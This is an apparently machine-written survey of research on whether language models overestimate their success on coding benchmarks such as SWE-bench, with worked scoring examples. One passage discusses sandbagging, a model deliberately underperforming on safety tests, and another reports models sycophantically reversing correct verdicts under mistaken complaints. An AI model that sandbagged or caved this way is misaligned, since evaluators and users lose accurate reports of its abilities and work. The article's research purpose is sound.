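# Do language models overestimate their own success on software engineering tasks?

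## Predicting one's own success on a coding task, and how such predictions are scored

In research on language models, self-prediction means a model's estimate of the probability that it will succeed, or has succeeded, at a given task. Software engineering is a good setting for studying self-prediction because automated tests determine whether code works, so researchers can compare each estimate with the actual outcome. Reliable estimates made before the work would help people decide which tasks to delegate to coding agents (language models that can read files, run commands and edit code on their own). Reliable estimates made afterwards would help them decide which changes still need human review.

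OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) uses a GitHub bug report, or "issue", as an example of a good benchmark task. The bug is in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. Its function kernS, which turns text into a mathematical expression, crashed on "(2*x)/(x-1)" because the code used a variable before giving it a value. Suppose a model reads the issue, looks through the code and estimates an 80% chance of fixing the bug. It then writes a patch, meaning a set of edits. A test hidden from the model runs kernS on the same text and checks that it returns the right expression. If the patch passes, the estimate was off by 20 percentage points, and if it fails, by 80. One result is weak evidence about the estimate, since a model whose 80% estimate is accurate will still fail one time in five. Benchmarks supply several hundred results, which together are stronger evidence.

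### The benchmarks

The SymPy bug comes from the benchmark that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced in *SWE-bench* (2023). They began with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294 that resolved an issue and came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. A model's patch succeeds only if it passes all the tests for the task. The tests that used to fail check that the issue is gone, and those that already passed, a median of 51 per task, check that the patch broke nothing else.

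SWE-bench Verified is a 500-task subset of SWE-bench that OpenAI made in 2024. OpenAI paid 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the original tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests. Three developers reviewed each task, and one severe complaint was enough to exclude it. Success means the same as in SWE-bench. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, still carries the label "Flawed".

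*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), from the data company Scale AI, presents a harder set of 1,865 problems from 41 repositories; 731 of the problems are public. The set excludes trivial edits, and its average reference solution changes 107 lines across 4.1 files. By comparison, 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need only a line or two changed. A solution must again make the failing tests pass without breaking those that already pass. The task text lists extra requirements and, where relevant, the function names that the tests expect.

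BigCodeBench contains 1,140 self-contained Python tasks, with no repository to search. The tasks span 139 libraries and seven domains, including computation and cryptography, according to *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025). For each task, the model writes a function from a description, and the function must pass every test case. There are 5.6 test cases per task on average, and *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) reports that they cover about 99% of the code's branches.

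Terminal-Bench tests agents on 89 command-line tasks, including compiling code, training models and configuring systems (*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026). In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compare a task to a timed exam. The agent gets an instruction, a prepared software environment and limits on processor, memory and time, and the tests run once it stops. Timeouts caused more than half of the failed attempts they examined, so a model that predicts its own success on this benchmark is partly predicting whether it will finish in time. Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of the tasks in version 2.1, released in May.

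All five benchmarks score an attempt as a pass or a fail. This makes scoring simple, but it means a prediction is judged by whether the tests pass, which is not quite the same as whether the bug is fixed. The prompt's wording can blur the two. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tell a model that has just submitted a patch that the repository will now undergo testing, then ask how likely it is "that your edits have resolved the issue". A model could correctly judge that it had resolved the issue and still be scored as wrong, if a test requires something the issue never mentioned.

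### When the question comes, and who answers it

An estimate of success depends on what the estimator has seen. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example in which an engineer wants an error in an authentication service fixed. Before any code exists, a model puts the chance of success at 72%. A second agent on the same model, watching the work in progress, gives 78%, and a third, reading the finished patch, gives 92%. A fourth, told to look for bugs, still gives 85%, but the patch fails.

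An advance estimate is one made before any attempt at the task, so researchers have to keep the model from starting work while it estimates. Kaddour and colleagues let the estimating agent read the repository but block it from running code or changing files, because they reason that an agent free to experiment might anchor on its own half-finished solution. Barkan and colleagues, working with BigCodeBench, instruct the model not to solve the problem, warn it that a later failure would be a very costly mistake, and accept only a percentage in reply. They also allow reasoning models no hidden reasoning. Otherwise, such a model could solve a short task before answering, and its estimate would describe a finished solution. As a result, these estimates come from models that could not think about the task before answering.

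Kaddour and colleagues collect estimates during the work, after 25%, 50% and 75% of an agent's steps. Barkan and colleagues, on SWE-bench Verified, collect one after every tool call (each command the model runs), up to a limit of 70. The first of these follows a single action, so it is nearly, but not strictly, an advance estimate. An after-the-fact estimate is made once the model has submitted or proposed a solution, but without knowing the test results.

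The experiments also differ in which instance of the model gives the estimate. In the SWE-bench experiment by Barkan and colleagues, the model answers within its own working session, where it can see all its earlier commands and estimates. Kaddour and colleagues instead ask a fresh instance of the same model to judge an agent like itself, and that instance knows only what they show it. Because the underlying model is the same in both roles, differences between an early and a late estimate should reflect information and not ability. A model that gives estimates in its own session may also be biased toward a plan it has already committed to. The BigCodeBench experiment falls somewhere between these arrangements. Its prompt addresses the model as "you", but the prediction and the solution come from separate prompts, so the model doesn't see its prediction when it writes the solution.

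Kaddour and colleagues write the quantity they want as

P(IS) = P(agent_M succeeds on t | I)

where IS stands for "I succeed", M is the underlying model, t is the task, and I is the information available at the moment of asking. I may hold only the issue and the repository, or also a partial record of the work, or the proposed patch. Changing the time of asking changes I and leaves the rest of the formula alone.

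The formula provides a calibration check that needs no test results. Over a large set of tasks, well-calibrated estimates must average out to the success rate at every stage, because nothing the estimator reads along the way changes how many of those tasks the agent will solve. The estimate for a single task can properly rise from 72% to 92%, but if the average over the whole set rises by 20 points, the early average, the late average, or both were wrong.

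Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced the notation in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study of question answering from the AI company Anthropic. They trained models to estimate the chance of getting a question right without seeing a proposed answer, and called this P(IK), for "I know". They also had models propose an answer and then estimate P(True), the probability that it was correct. Estimates made before attempting a task derive from P(IK), and those made afterwards derive from P(True). Their larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in the right format, but had trouble keeping P(IK) calibrated on new kinds of task.

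Recalling the capital of France is a single act, whereas fixing a bug takes a chain of searches, edits and commands, any of which can make the attempt fail. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that multiplying a model's confidence at each step does not reliably predict whether the whole run will succeed, even if the model is well calibrated at each step. Each step builds on the agent's own earlier output, so errors at different steps tend to occur together. If ten steps each succeed 95% of the time, the chance of a run without errors is 60% when the errors are independent, but 95% when they all fall in the same runs. Researchers studying coding agents therefore ask the model directly about the outcome of the whole run, using prompting alone, without the special training behind P(IK).

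### Scoring the estimates

Let N be the number of tasks, pᵢ the estimate for task i, and yᵢ the outcome, which is 1 if the solution passes the tests and 0 if it does not. The overconfidence gap is the mean estimate minus the success rate:

gap = (1/N) Σ pᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ

If the model's mean estimate minus its actual success rate is positive, the model is overconfident, and if it is negative, the model is underconfident. Both main studies report this gap, and most headlines about models overrating themselves are based on it. However, the gap can be small even when the individual estimates are poor, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Suppose a model solves four tasks out of ten, but gives 100% to four of the tasks it fails and 0% to the other six. Its mean estimate is 40%, so the gap is zero, even though eight of its ten estimates are completely wrong.

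Calibration is stricter. It requires agreement at each level of confidence, so that the model solves 70% of the tasks to which it gave 70%, and likewise for every other number it uses:

P(y = 1 | p = q) = q, for every q

With a few hundred tasks there are rarely enough estimates at exactly 70% to check this, so researchers sort the estimates into bands. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average distance between confidence and success across the bands, with each band weighted by its size:

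ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is a band, |Bₘ| is the number of tasks in it, acc(Bₘ) is the share of those tasks that the model solved, and conf(Bₘ) is the model's mean estimate for them. Papers define the bands differently. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which scores agents on SWE-bench Verified among other benchmarks, uses ten bands with about equal numbers of attempts in each, while *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses ten bands of equal width. The same estimates can produce a different ECE under each scheme, so comparing values across papers requires caution.

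Discrimination is the ability to give higher estimates to the tasks that will be solved than to those that will not. Its usual measure is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a graph, but the number has a plain meaning. Pick one solved task and one failed task at random, and the AUROC is the chance that the solved one had the higher estimate. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) spells out the usual treatment of ties, which earn half credit:

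AUROC = P(p⁺ > p⁻) + ½ P(p⁺ = p⁻)

with p⁺ the estimate for the solved task and p⁻ the estimate for the failed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. Only the order counts, so subtracting 30 points from every estimate would leave the AUROC where it was.

The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is the mean squared difference between estimate and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

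A lower Brier score is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The score reflects both whether predictions are too high or too low overall and how well they separate successes from failures. The gap measures only the first, and the AUROC only the second. The Brier score is therefore a fair single summary, but it doesn't show which problem caused a poor result.

An invented example shows how far these measures can part company. A model attempts ten tasks and solves four. Three predictors have given estimates for the same ten tasks:

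| Predictor | Estimates | Gap | AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% for all ten | +0.40 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B | 90% for the four solved, 70% for the six failed | +0.38 | 1 | 0.298 | 0.46 |
| C | 40% for all ten | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0 |

Predictor A has four errors of 0.2 and six of 0.8, so its Brier score is (4 × 0.04 + 6 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.40. B's score is (4 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.298, and C's is (4 × 0.36 + 6 × 0.16) / 10 = 0.24. A's score exceeds C's by 0.16, the square of A's gap. When a predictor gives the same number every time, its Brier score is the squared gap plus a fixed amount set by the success rate, so it can improve its score only by reducing the gap.

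A and B have almost the same gap, but B gave every solved task a higher probability than every failed one. A user could therefore accept every task above 80%, reject the rest and make no mistakes. C has the best Brier score and a perfect ECE, but it doesn't help a user choose between two tasks. Any predictor that always gives the overall success rate is likewise perfectly calibrated but carries no information about individual tasks. B is the only one of the three that does carry such information, and it has the worst ECE.

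Bias in the overall level of estimates and ignorance about particular tasks are therefore different faults that need different corrections. Subtracting 40 points from all of A's estimates makes them the same as C's, which is as far as this correction can improve them. Subtracting 38 points from B's leaves 52% for the solved tasks and 32% for the failed ones, with a Brier score of about 0.15, well below C's. Without the correction, though, B's ability to distinguish between tasks may not help someone decide which to accept. Someone who earns a dollar for each success, loses one for each failure and accepts any task with an estimate above 50% would accept all ten using B's estimates and lose two dollars overall. Using C's estimates, the same person would decline every task and lose nothing.

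AIMS's *SWE-bench Verified*, a data page from a Stanford laboratory, gives a reference point for how high an AUROC one could reasonably hope for. It records the results of 134 agents on all 500 tasks, or 67,000 outcomes, and fits them with a statistical model that has one number for each agent's ability and one for each task's difficulty. The probability of success depends only on the difference between the two. Fitted on 80% of the outcomes, this model reaches an AUROC of 0.94 on the rest, so success on these tasks is far from random. But the statistical model has two advantages over a language model predicting its own success. It uses other agents' results on the same task, which the language model cannot see, and part of its AUROC comes from telling strong agents from weak ones, which does not help a single model tell which tasks it will solve.

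The number of tasks limits what each measure can establish. Kaddour and colleagues used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. At a success rate of 30%, that sample gives a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so sampling error cannot explain a gap of 30 or 40 points between predicted and actual success. This is enough to show that a model's estimates are too high on the whole. The sample gives only weak evidence about whether the model can tell its likely successes from its likely failures, because the 95% intervals for the AUROC are roughly 0.25 wide, which makes a value of 0.6 hard to distinguish from guessing.

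Barkan and colleagues call the models they tested "systematically overconfident", and Kaddour and colleagues call the pattern "agentic overconfidence". In both studies, every model's average advance estimate was higher than its success rate. The claim is that the errors run in the same direction across models and tasks, which leaves open how well models tell one task from another. The gap could have other causes. One is that the benchmarks may be hard. Overconfidence tends to grow with difficulty and turn into underconfidence on easy tasks, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect, and a model whose estimates barely change with difficulty will look overconfident on any set of tasks it mostly fails. Hidden tests may also reject correct patches, making the measured success rate lower than the true one. It is also possible that the percentage a model states has little to do with what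 it acts on when failure has consequences. The models in both studies have since had successors, which may no longer show the gap.

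## The case for systematic overconfidence: predictions made before the work

In studies by Barkan et al. and Kaddour et al., every model tested predicted more successes before starting work than it went on to achieve. Both groups call this overconfidence systematic, a term that must be defined so that evidence could show the claim to be false.

Some papers use the term "systematic overconfidence" loosely. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) applies it to any positive gap between confidence and success rate. By that rule, a model that gives itself a 50% chance on each of 100 tasks and solves 48 is systematically overconfident, though chance could easily explain the difference. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses the term for an imagined code-reviewing agent that is right only 55% of the time when it reports 90% confidence.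 That error is large, but the example involves only one agent doing one job for one team.

The claim is that models' estimates of their success exceed their actual success rates on average, even when researchers change the model, the tasks, or the wording or timing of the request. A model whose estimates averaged below its success rate on an ordinary benchmark would count against the claim, and so would a gap that turned negative when researchers reworded the question. The claim doesn't specify the gap's cause or its size, which could be 10 points for one model and 70 for another. It also doesn't require every estimate to be too high, since a model that states 70% and then solves the task was, if anything, too cautious.

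Agreement among many models is weaker evidence than it looks. Developers train their models on overlapping text, and all the models in a study face the same tasks, so an unrepresentative set of tasks can skew the gap between predicted and actual success in the same direction for every model. Adding a second benchmark with a different kind of task therefore strengthens the case more than adding a tenth model to the first benchmark.

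### Short tasks, with reasoning switched off

The first experiment by Barkan and colleagues tests Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models on the 1,140 Python tasks in BigCodeBench. The newest GPT model tested is GPT-5.1, and the Claude models range from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5.

Barkan and colleagues asked each model how likely it would be to solve the problem correctly in a single attempt. The prompt warns of a costly mistake only if the model predicts success, has to solve the problem "at a later date" and then fails. They wanted wording that would encourage judicious estimates without telling the models outright to avoid overconfidence.

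This wording makes a low number the safe reply, so if the warning affects the estimates at all, it should lower them. A leading question is therefore unlikely to explain the overestimates.

Even so, all the models overestimated their success rates. Barkan and colleagues chart each model's predicted and actual rates without tabulating them, but task counts from their contract experiment, in which models accept or decline paid tasks, put limits on the actual rates. Before they added GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, all the models had solved the same 271 of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks and failed the same 193, so each of those earlier models must have solved between 24% and 83% of the benchmark. With that many tasks, the margin of error on a success rate is at most 3 percentage points either way, so sampling error can explain only a very small gap between predicted and actual rates.

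On 464 tasks, about 41% of the benchmark, the earlier models either all succeeded or all failed. A model could predict its results on those tasks from their general difficulty, without any information about its own strengths. On the other 676, some models succeeded and others failed, so a good estimate required some information about the particular model's abilities.

Most of the models could tell success from failure better than chance, with AUROCs above 0.5. Barkan and colleagues ranked the models in each family by general capability, measured as the average of four benchmark scores. Neither the Llama nor the GPT models showed any trend. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell with each step up in capability, and the AUROC appeared to rise. Even so, most Claude models had lower AUROCs than several of the Llama and GPT models.

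In the Claude result, the shrinking gap is less impressive than the AUROC. BigCodeBench is one of the four benchmarks in the capability score, so models with higher scores tend to solve more of its tasks. If a model gives the same average estimate as its predecessor but solves more tasks, its gap will be smaller even if it is no better at judging its own ability. The AUROC doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on the order of the estimates.

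Switching off hidden reasoning kept models from solving the task before they answered, but the estimation prompt doesn't mention the restriction. GPT-5.1 can normally reason before it writes code, so it may have been predicting its usual performance rather than its performance without reasoning. This could have inflated the gap for the reasoning models, but it can't explain the gap for the Llama models, which have no hidden reasoning to switch off. In the experiment on SWE-bench Verified, where tasks are too long to solve in hidden reasoning, Barkan and colleagues left reasoning on for four models (o1, GPT-5.1, Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5), and all four were overconfident.

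Barkan and colleagues also apply their findings to safety testing. Some researchers worry that a model might "sandbag", or deliberately score below its ability on a test. To hit a chosen score, the model has to know which tasks it would otherwise solve. Suppose it expects to solve 80 out of 100 tasks, would really solve 50 of those 80, and wants to score 40. If it deliberately fails a random half of the 80, it ends up with about 25. Barkan and colleagues expect the models they tested to undershoot their target scores by enough for evaluators to notice. This protection would disappear if models became well calibrated, so the result is reassuring only about the models they tested.

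### Long tasks, with the repository open to inspection

Kaddour and colleagues studied much larger tasks, 100 of them drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro. They tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A coding agent built on each model attempted every task, in runs of up to about 15 minutes. The estimating agent had read-only access to the repository and could search its files and look through its past changes. It was instructed to explore the repository, understand the issue and then estimate the probability of success.

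This estimator is in a far better position than a model that sees a BigCodeBench problem and must reply with just a number, because it can examine the code that needs changing and take many steps before it answers. For example, one task was to add a new dark-mode setting to qutebrowser, a web browser. The estimator gave 45% and said the biggest risk was not knowing the exact name that the underlying browser engine uses for the setting, since it had no outside reference to consult. The patch failed, and Kaddour and colleagues judge that the estimator had identified the core risk, so its estimate evidently drew on the specific task.

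On average, though, the estimates were far too high:

| Model | Success rate | Mean advance estimate | Gap | AUROC | Brier | Brier with the gap subtracted | Brier for always stating the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | +0.35 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | +0.77 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | +0.37 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

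The last two columns can be calculated from the others. Subtracting a model's gap from all its estimates lowers its Brier score by the square of the gap, and a forecaster who gives the success rate r as the estimate for every task scores r(1 − r).

All three Brier scores are worse than the 0.25 a model would get by answering 50% every time. Most of the avoidable error comes from the overall level of the estimates. Subtracting the gap between each model's average estimate and its success rate brings the scores within 0.01 or 0.02 of the score of a forecaster who knew only that success rate and nothing about the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 has the highest AUROC, but its corrected estimates are no better than that forecaster's. It ranks tasks slightly better than chance, and its estimates vary more from task to task than this ability justifies.

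The expected calibration error (ECE) helps separate bias from noise. If a model's estimates were right on average but noisy, its high estimates would tend to be too high and its low ones too low, so it would be underconfident in some confidence bands. Errors in opposite directions add up in the ECE but offset each other in the gap between average confidence and success rate, so the two figures match only when no band is underconfident. They match to two decimal places for GPT-5.2-Codex (0.35) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.77), and Claude Opus 4.5 has an ECE of 0.38 and a gap of 0.37. The models therefore overestimate their success across nearly the whole range of stated confidence, including on tasks they rated as risky.

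The AUROCs are much less certain. Kaddour and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude Opus 4.5. Neither interval excludes 0.50, the value expected from guessing. Gemini 3 Pro solved only 22 tasks, so its AUROC is based on the least evidence.

Gemini 3 Pro's mean estimate of 99% may be a different kind of failure, which Kaddour and colleagues describe as a reluctance to express uncertainty. If the model gives nearly the same estimate for every task, the gap between its predicted and actual success mostly reflects how often it fails on this benchmark. The other two models' mean estimates, 70% and 64%, express some uncertainty, so their gaps are better evidence of misjudgement.

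Asking several models gives a user little protection against overconfidence. The three models' advance estimates were all on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, and Kaddour and colleagues count only 13% of those agreements as correct. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 99%, so no more than a couple can have been below 50%, and agreement almost always meant that all three models predicted success.

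### Whether the wording produces the gap

The two studies used quite different prompts. Barkan and colleagues warned of a costly mistake, while Kaddour and colleagues asked the models to explore and then give an estimate. For SWE-bench Verified, Barkan and colleagues wrote a third prompt, which said that good calibration was essential, that some tasks might be impossible, and that accurate estimates mattered more than solving the task. The models were overconfident under all three prompts, though with the third they gave their first estimate only after running one command.

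But the tasks changed along with the prompts, and so did most of the models. The contract experiment comes closest to a controlled comparison. Barkan and colleagues asked the models about some of the same BigCodeBench tasks in different words, and every model again expected too many successes, but they do not compare the two sets of estimates task by task. Estimates were too high overall under all four reasonable prompts, but these results don't show by how many points a change of wording would widen or narrow the gap. Comparing the 77-point gap for Gemini 3 Pro with a gap from BigCodeBench would mix the effects of the prompt, the model and the benchmark.

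*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) suggests that whether a model appears overconfident can depend on what it is asked. The study tested 12 models on 38 tasks in eight domains, including coding. After each answer, the model rated its confidence, its ability and the effort the task required from 1 to 10, and the researchers converted these ratings into rough estimates of success. The estimates based on confidence and ability were "almost universally optimistic", but those based on effort were too low in several cases. This doesn't contradict the claim that models overestimate their success in advance, because the ratings came after the work and a rating of effort is not a stated probability. It does mean that the claim, which covers questions about success, may not extend to every question a model could answer about itself.

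Bhattacharyya and colleagues also ran a test before the work, in which six models could decline questions from the harder tasks after reflecting on their confidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 35.2% right on the questions it chose to answer, compared with 28.2% when it had to answer everything. For Gemini 3 Flash the figures were 52.8% and 52.4%, so declining hardly changed its accuracy. Kaddour and colleagues found a similar split, with Claude Opus 4.5 showing some apparent ability to sort tasks and Gemini 3 Pro next to none. The parallel is loose because the models and tasks differ, and the models that could decline were not asked for a probability.

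### Advance estimates outside coding

Kaddour and colleagues posted their study in February 2026. Later that year, Kale's *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reported similar tests of two newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which estimated their probability of success before answering questions of fact, mathematics and logic. Averaged over the two models, the AUROC was 0.61 for facts, 0.61 for mathematics and 0.73 for logic. The first two figures are close to those of GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro. Because they are based on 1,800 questions per domain, they make it more plausible that the coding results also reflect a weak but real ability to tell successes from failures in advance.

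Kale's study can't show whether the models were overconfident or underconfident, though, because it reports expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy but not its direction. Kale also selected questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of each sample. This selection partly determined the success rate, and therefore any gap between confidence and success.

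A test from November 2026 does report the direction of the error. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its probability of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it settled only nine, or about 10%. It was overconfident in every confidence band. It settled two of the 42 conjectures it rated between 50% and 59%, and three of the eight it rated between 80% and 89%. The AUROC was 0.71, so the estimates were useful for ranking the conjectures even though they were far too high. According to the paper, the model repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction (a way to turn the conjecture into a simpler problem) for a full proof.

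As in the coding studies, the model's predictions of success were much too high overall, but their ranking gave some indication of which problems it was more likely to solve. This is only modest support for the claim that overconfidence extends across tasks, because it comes from one model working on problems that mathematicians had not solved. It doesn't establish how overconfident the same model would be about fixing a bug.

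Newer models can underestimate their own speed. *AgentTime* (2026) compares agents' forecasts of how long 222 tasks would take them with the actual times. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each gave a median forecast of 15 minutes, but their median running times were 6, 10 and 13 minutes, respectively. People, by contrast, usually underestimate how long tasks will take them. An explanation of overconfidence as a general habit of self-praise would have to account for these forecasts. The forecasts are consistent with a narrower explanation, that models overlook the ways a plausible solution can fail, but neither of the coding studies tests it.

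Neither study includes a human comparison. An engineer who read the same issue and browsed the same repository might also expect 70 successes and see 35, and the gap would then be as much due to the nature of software tasks as to language models. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge the missing comparison and say that long coding tasks would make it far more expensive than the tests psychologists usually run. They point to work by Cash and colleagues on trivia and hand-drawn illustrations, in which models were typically about as good as people, or better, at predicting which answers they would get right. An agent's 70% is too high either way, but a human comparison would help someone decide whether to ask an engineer for the forecast instead.

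## Whether working on the task or reviewing the patch corrects the prediction

Before starting work, a model may overestimate its chance of success because it has not yet encountered the task's difficulties. If so, its overconfidence should shrink as it reads the code, tries a fix and sees the output of its commands. Both main studies tested this by collecting further estimates during and after the work.

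### Estimates from inside the working session

Barkan and colleagues ran ten models on SWE-bench Verified, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic. They counted GPT-5.1 twice because they tested it both without reasoning and at medium effort. A technical problem left them with 499 of the 500 tasks. On each task, the model gave an estimate after every tool call, up to the limit of 70 calls, and a final estimate after submitting its patch.

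Some runs end after a few calls and others go on much longer, so an average taken at the fiftieth call could cover only the tasks with long runs. Barkan and colleagues avoided this by carrying the model's last estimate in each run forward to all later steps. Every average therefore covers the same 499 tasks and can change only if the model changes its estimates.

Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident on average as it worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve with familiarity. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. They had also thought that training in reasoning would encourage models to correct course, but the reasoning models did no better than the others on either overconfidence or discrimination. Reasoning may even have hurt GPT-5.1, whose AUROC rose as it worked with reasoning off but not at medium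 effort.

For four of the ten models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning), the AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first call. In the Sonnet models it rose during the early steps and then fell below its starting value, because their confidence grew quickly on tasks they went on to solve and more slowly on tasks they went on to fail, where it eventually caught up. For example, a model might start at 70% on a task it will solve and 65% on one it will fail. After ten calls it might give them 90% and 70%, which separates them well, but after forty calls it might give 92% and 93%, which ranks them in the wrong order.

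The early rise shows that the Sonnet models picked up useful information. Their later estimates look more like a response to progress, since a patch gets closer to completion whether or not it is correct. The experiment doesn't test that explanation. Several of these models recovered some discrimination when they were asked in the final prompt about the patch they had just submitted.

### Estimates from a separate reader

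Kaddour and colleagues took the estimates from fresh instances of the model, which read either the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the agent's steps or the finished patch. The table also shows the advance estimates for comparison, with each AUROC in brackets.

| Model | Success rate | Before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 67% (0.53) | 63% (0.51) | 47% (0.53) | 73% (0.58) |
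| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 80% (0.64) | 67% (0.64) | 77% (0.51) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 58% (0.62) | 37% (0.52) | 17% (0.52) | 61% (0.55) |

Confidence fell during the run on 97% of the tasks for Claude and 71% for GPT, but it fell on successes and failures alike, and the average confidence of the two groups stayed within five points throughout. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet". The size of the fall was significantly related to the outcome only for Claude, whose confidence dropped by 46 points on runs that succeeded and by 38 on runs that failed. With three models tested and a p-value of 0.04, this difference could easily be chance, and it is not evidence that Claude could tell when a run was failing.

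Claude's gap fell from +0.10 at the halfway point to −0.10 at the 75% mark, which means it had become underconfident. This is an exception to the claim that models overestimate their success whenever they are asked, though the gap is only about as large as the margin of error for 100 tasks. The change also shows that a small gap doesn't mean a model can tell which runs will succeed. Claude's average estimate must have passed through the correct value between the two points, but its AUROC was 0.52 at both, so it got no better at picking out the successful runs.

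Models can lose confidence for equally poor reasons in conversation with a user. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) had five models check whether code patches met a list of requirements, then gave them a mistaken complaint with no failing example. The models became less confident about both correct and incorrect work, and they reversed their verdict on 12.2% of the requirements that the patches met.

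### Why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other

The Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked, while the readers in the other study grew less confident as they read. The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to any one cause.

One difference is that a Sonnet model was judging its own plan, while the separate reader saw only another agent's unfinished work. The reader's prompt also included questions about whether the approach was sound, whether the agent had found the root cause and whether there were signs of confusion, all of which encourage doubt. Barkan and colleagues told their models that some tasks might be impossible, but also that 70 calls were more than strictly necessary.

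The two experiments also use different tasks and have no models in common. SWE-bench Pro requires larger changes than SWE-bench Verified, so a reader three-quarters of the way through a run may see a fix that still lacks several pieces.

Estimating from within its own session doesn't always raise a model's confidence. GPT-4o is one counterexample, and Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found more outside coding in *Last Step Matters*. They had five open-weight models state their confidence at every step of long research tasks, most of which involved searching the web. Their average confidence fell from 77% halfway through to 65% at the end. The models succeeded 31% of the time, so finishing the work removed about a quarter of the gap between confidence and success. The expected calibration error equalled the gap at both points, which means the models were too confident across the whole range of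 estimates.

The best discrimination results for models that estimate as they work come from Li and colleagues, who tested three models on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78 at the halfway point and between 0.79 and 0.87 at the end, far above the 0.51 to 0.58 of the patch reviewers on SWE-bench Pro. The difference may be due to the kind of failure, since an agent on Terminal-Bench can often see that a program has crashed or that a job is still running, whereas a patch that will fail a hidden test may look the same as one that will pass. A model can therefore learn a good deal about its chances by working on a task, at least where failures are visible. Li and colleagues don't report the overconfidence gap on Terminal-Bench, so it is unclear whether the models' estimates were also too high there.

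### What a finished patch adds

In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, reviewers of the finished patches predicted success rates of 73% for GPT (actual rate 35%), 77% for Gemini (22%) and 61% for Claude (27%). For 72% of the patches that failed, they estimated the chance of success at 70% or higher.

Claude's average had been 17% when it read three-quarters of the record, so the finished patch raised it by 44 points. As a reviewer, Claude received the issue, the patch and the patched repository, but not the record of how the agent got there, so it had different information from the mid-run reader, not just more. A tidy patch made Claude more confident than an unfinished record full of searches and false starts, but its predictions barely separated working fixes from failed ones, with an AUROC of 0.52 in one case and 0.55 in the other.

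All three models had a higher AUROC before the work than after it. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, and three models would agree on a direction by chance one time in four, so the results don't establish that seeing the patch makes judgement worse. But they make it unlikely that seeing the patch helps much.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that the patch acts as an anchor, drawing the reviewer's attention to how plausible the code looks and away from how hard the task is. In their example, the qutebrowser task, the estimating agent gave a 45% chance of success because it could not look up the exact name of a setting. The reviewer could not look it up either, so the same uncertainty remained. But the patch contained a name, along with sensible-looking handling for different software versions, and the reviewer judged the logic sound and gave the patch, which failed, an 82% chance of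 success.

Other findings fit this explanation, though one example that the researchers picked themselves can't establish it. Claude's AUROC returned to 0.64 when a prompt told the reviewer to look for bugs. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had three models judge patches that 35 coding agents had submitted for 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The more capable the agent, the more often the judges accepted its failed patches, even after Li allowed for differences between tasks. Stronger agents may write more convincing mistakes. Showing the judges the agent's own closing message did not make them more lenient, so the code itself seems to persuade them.

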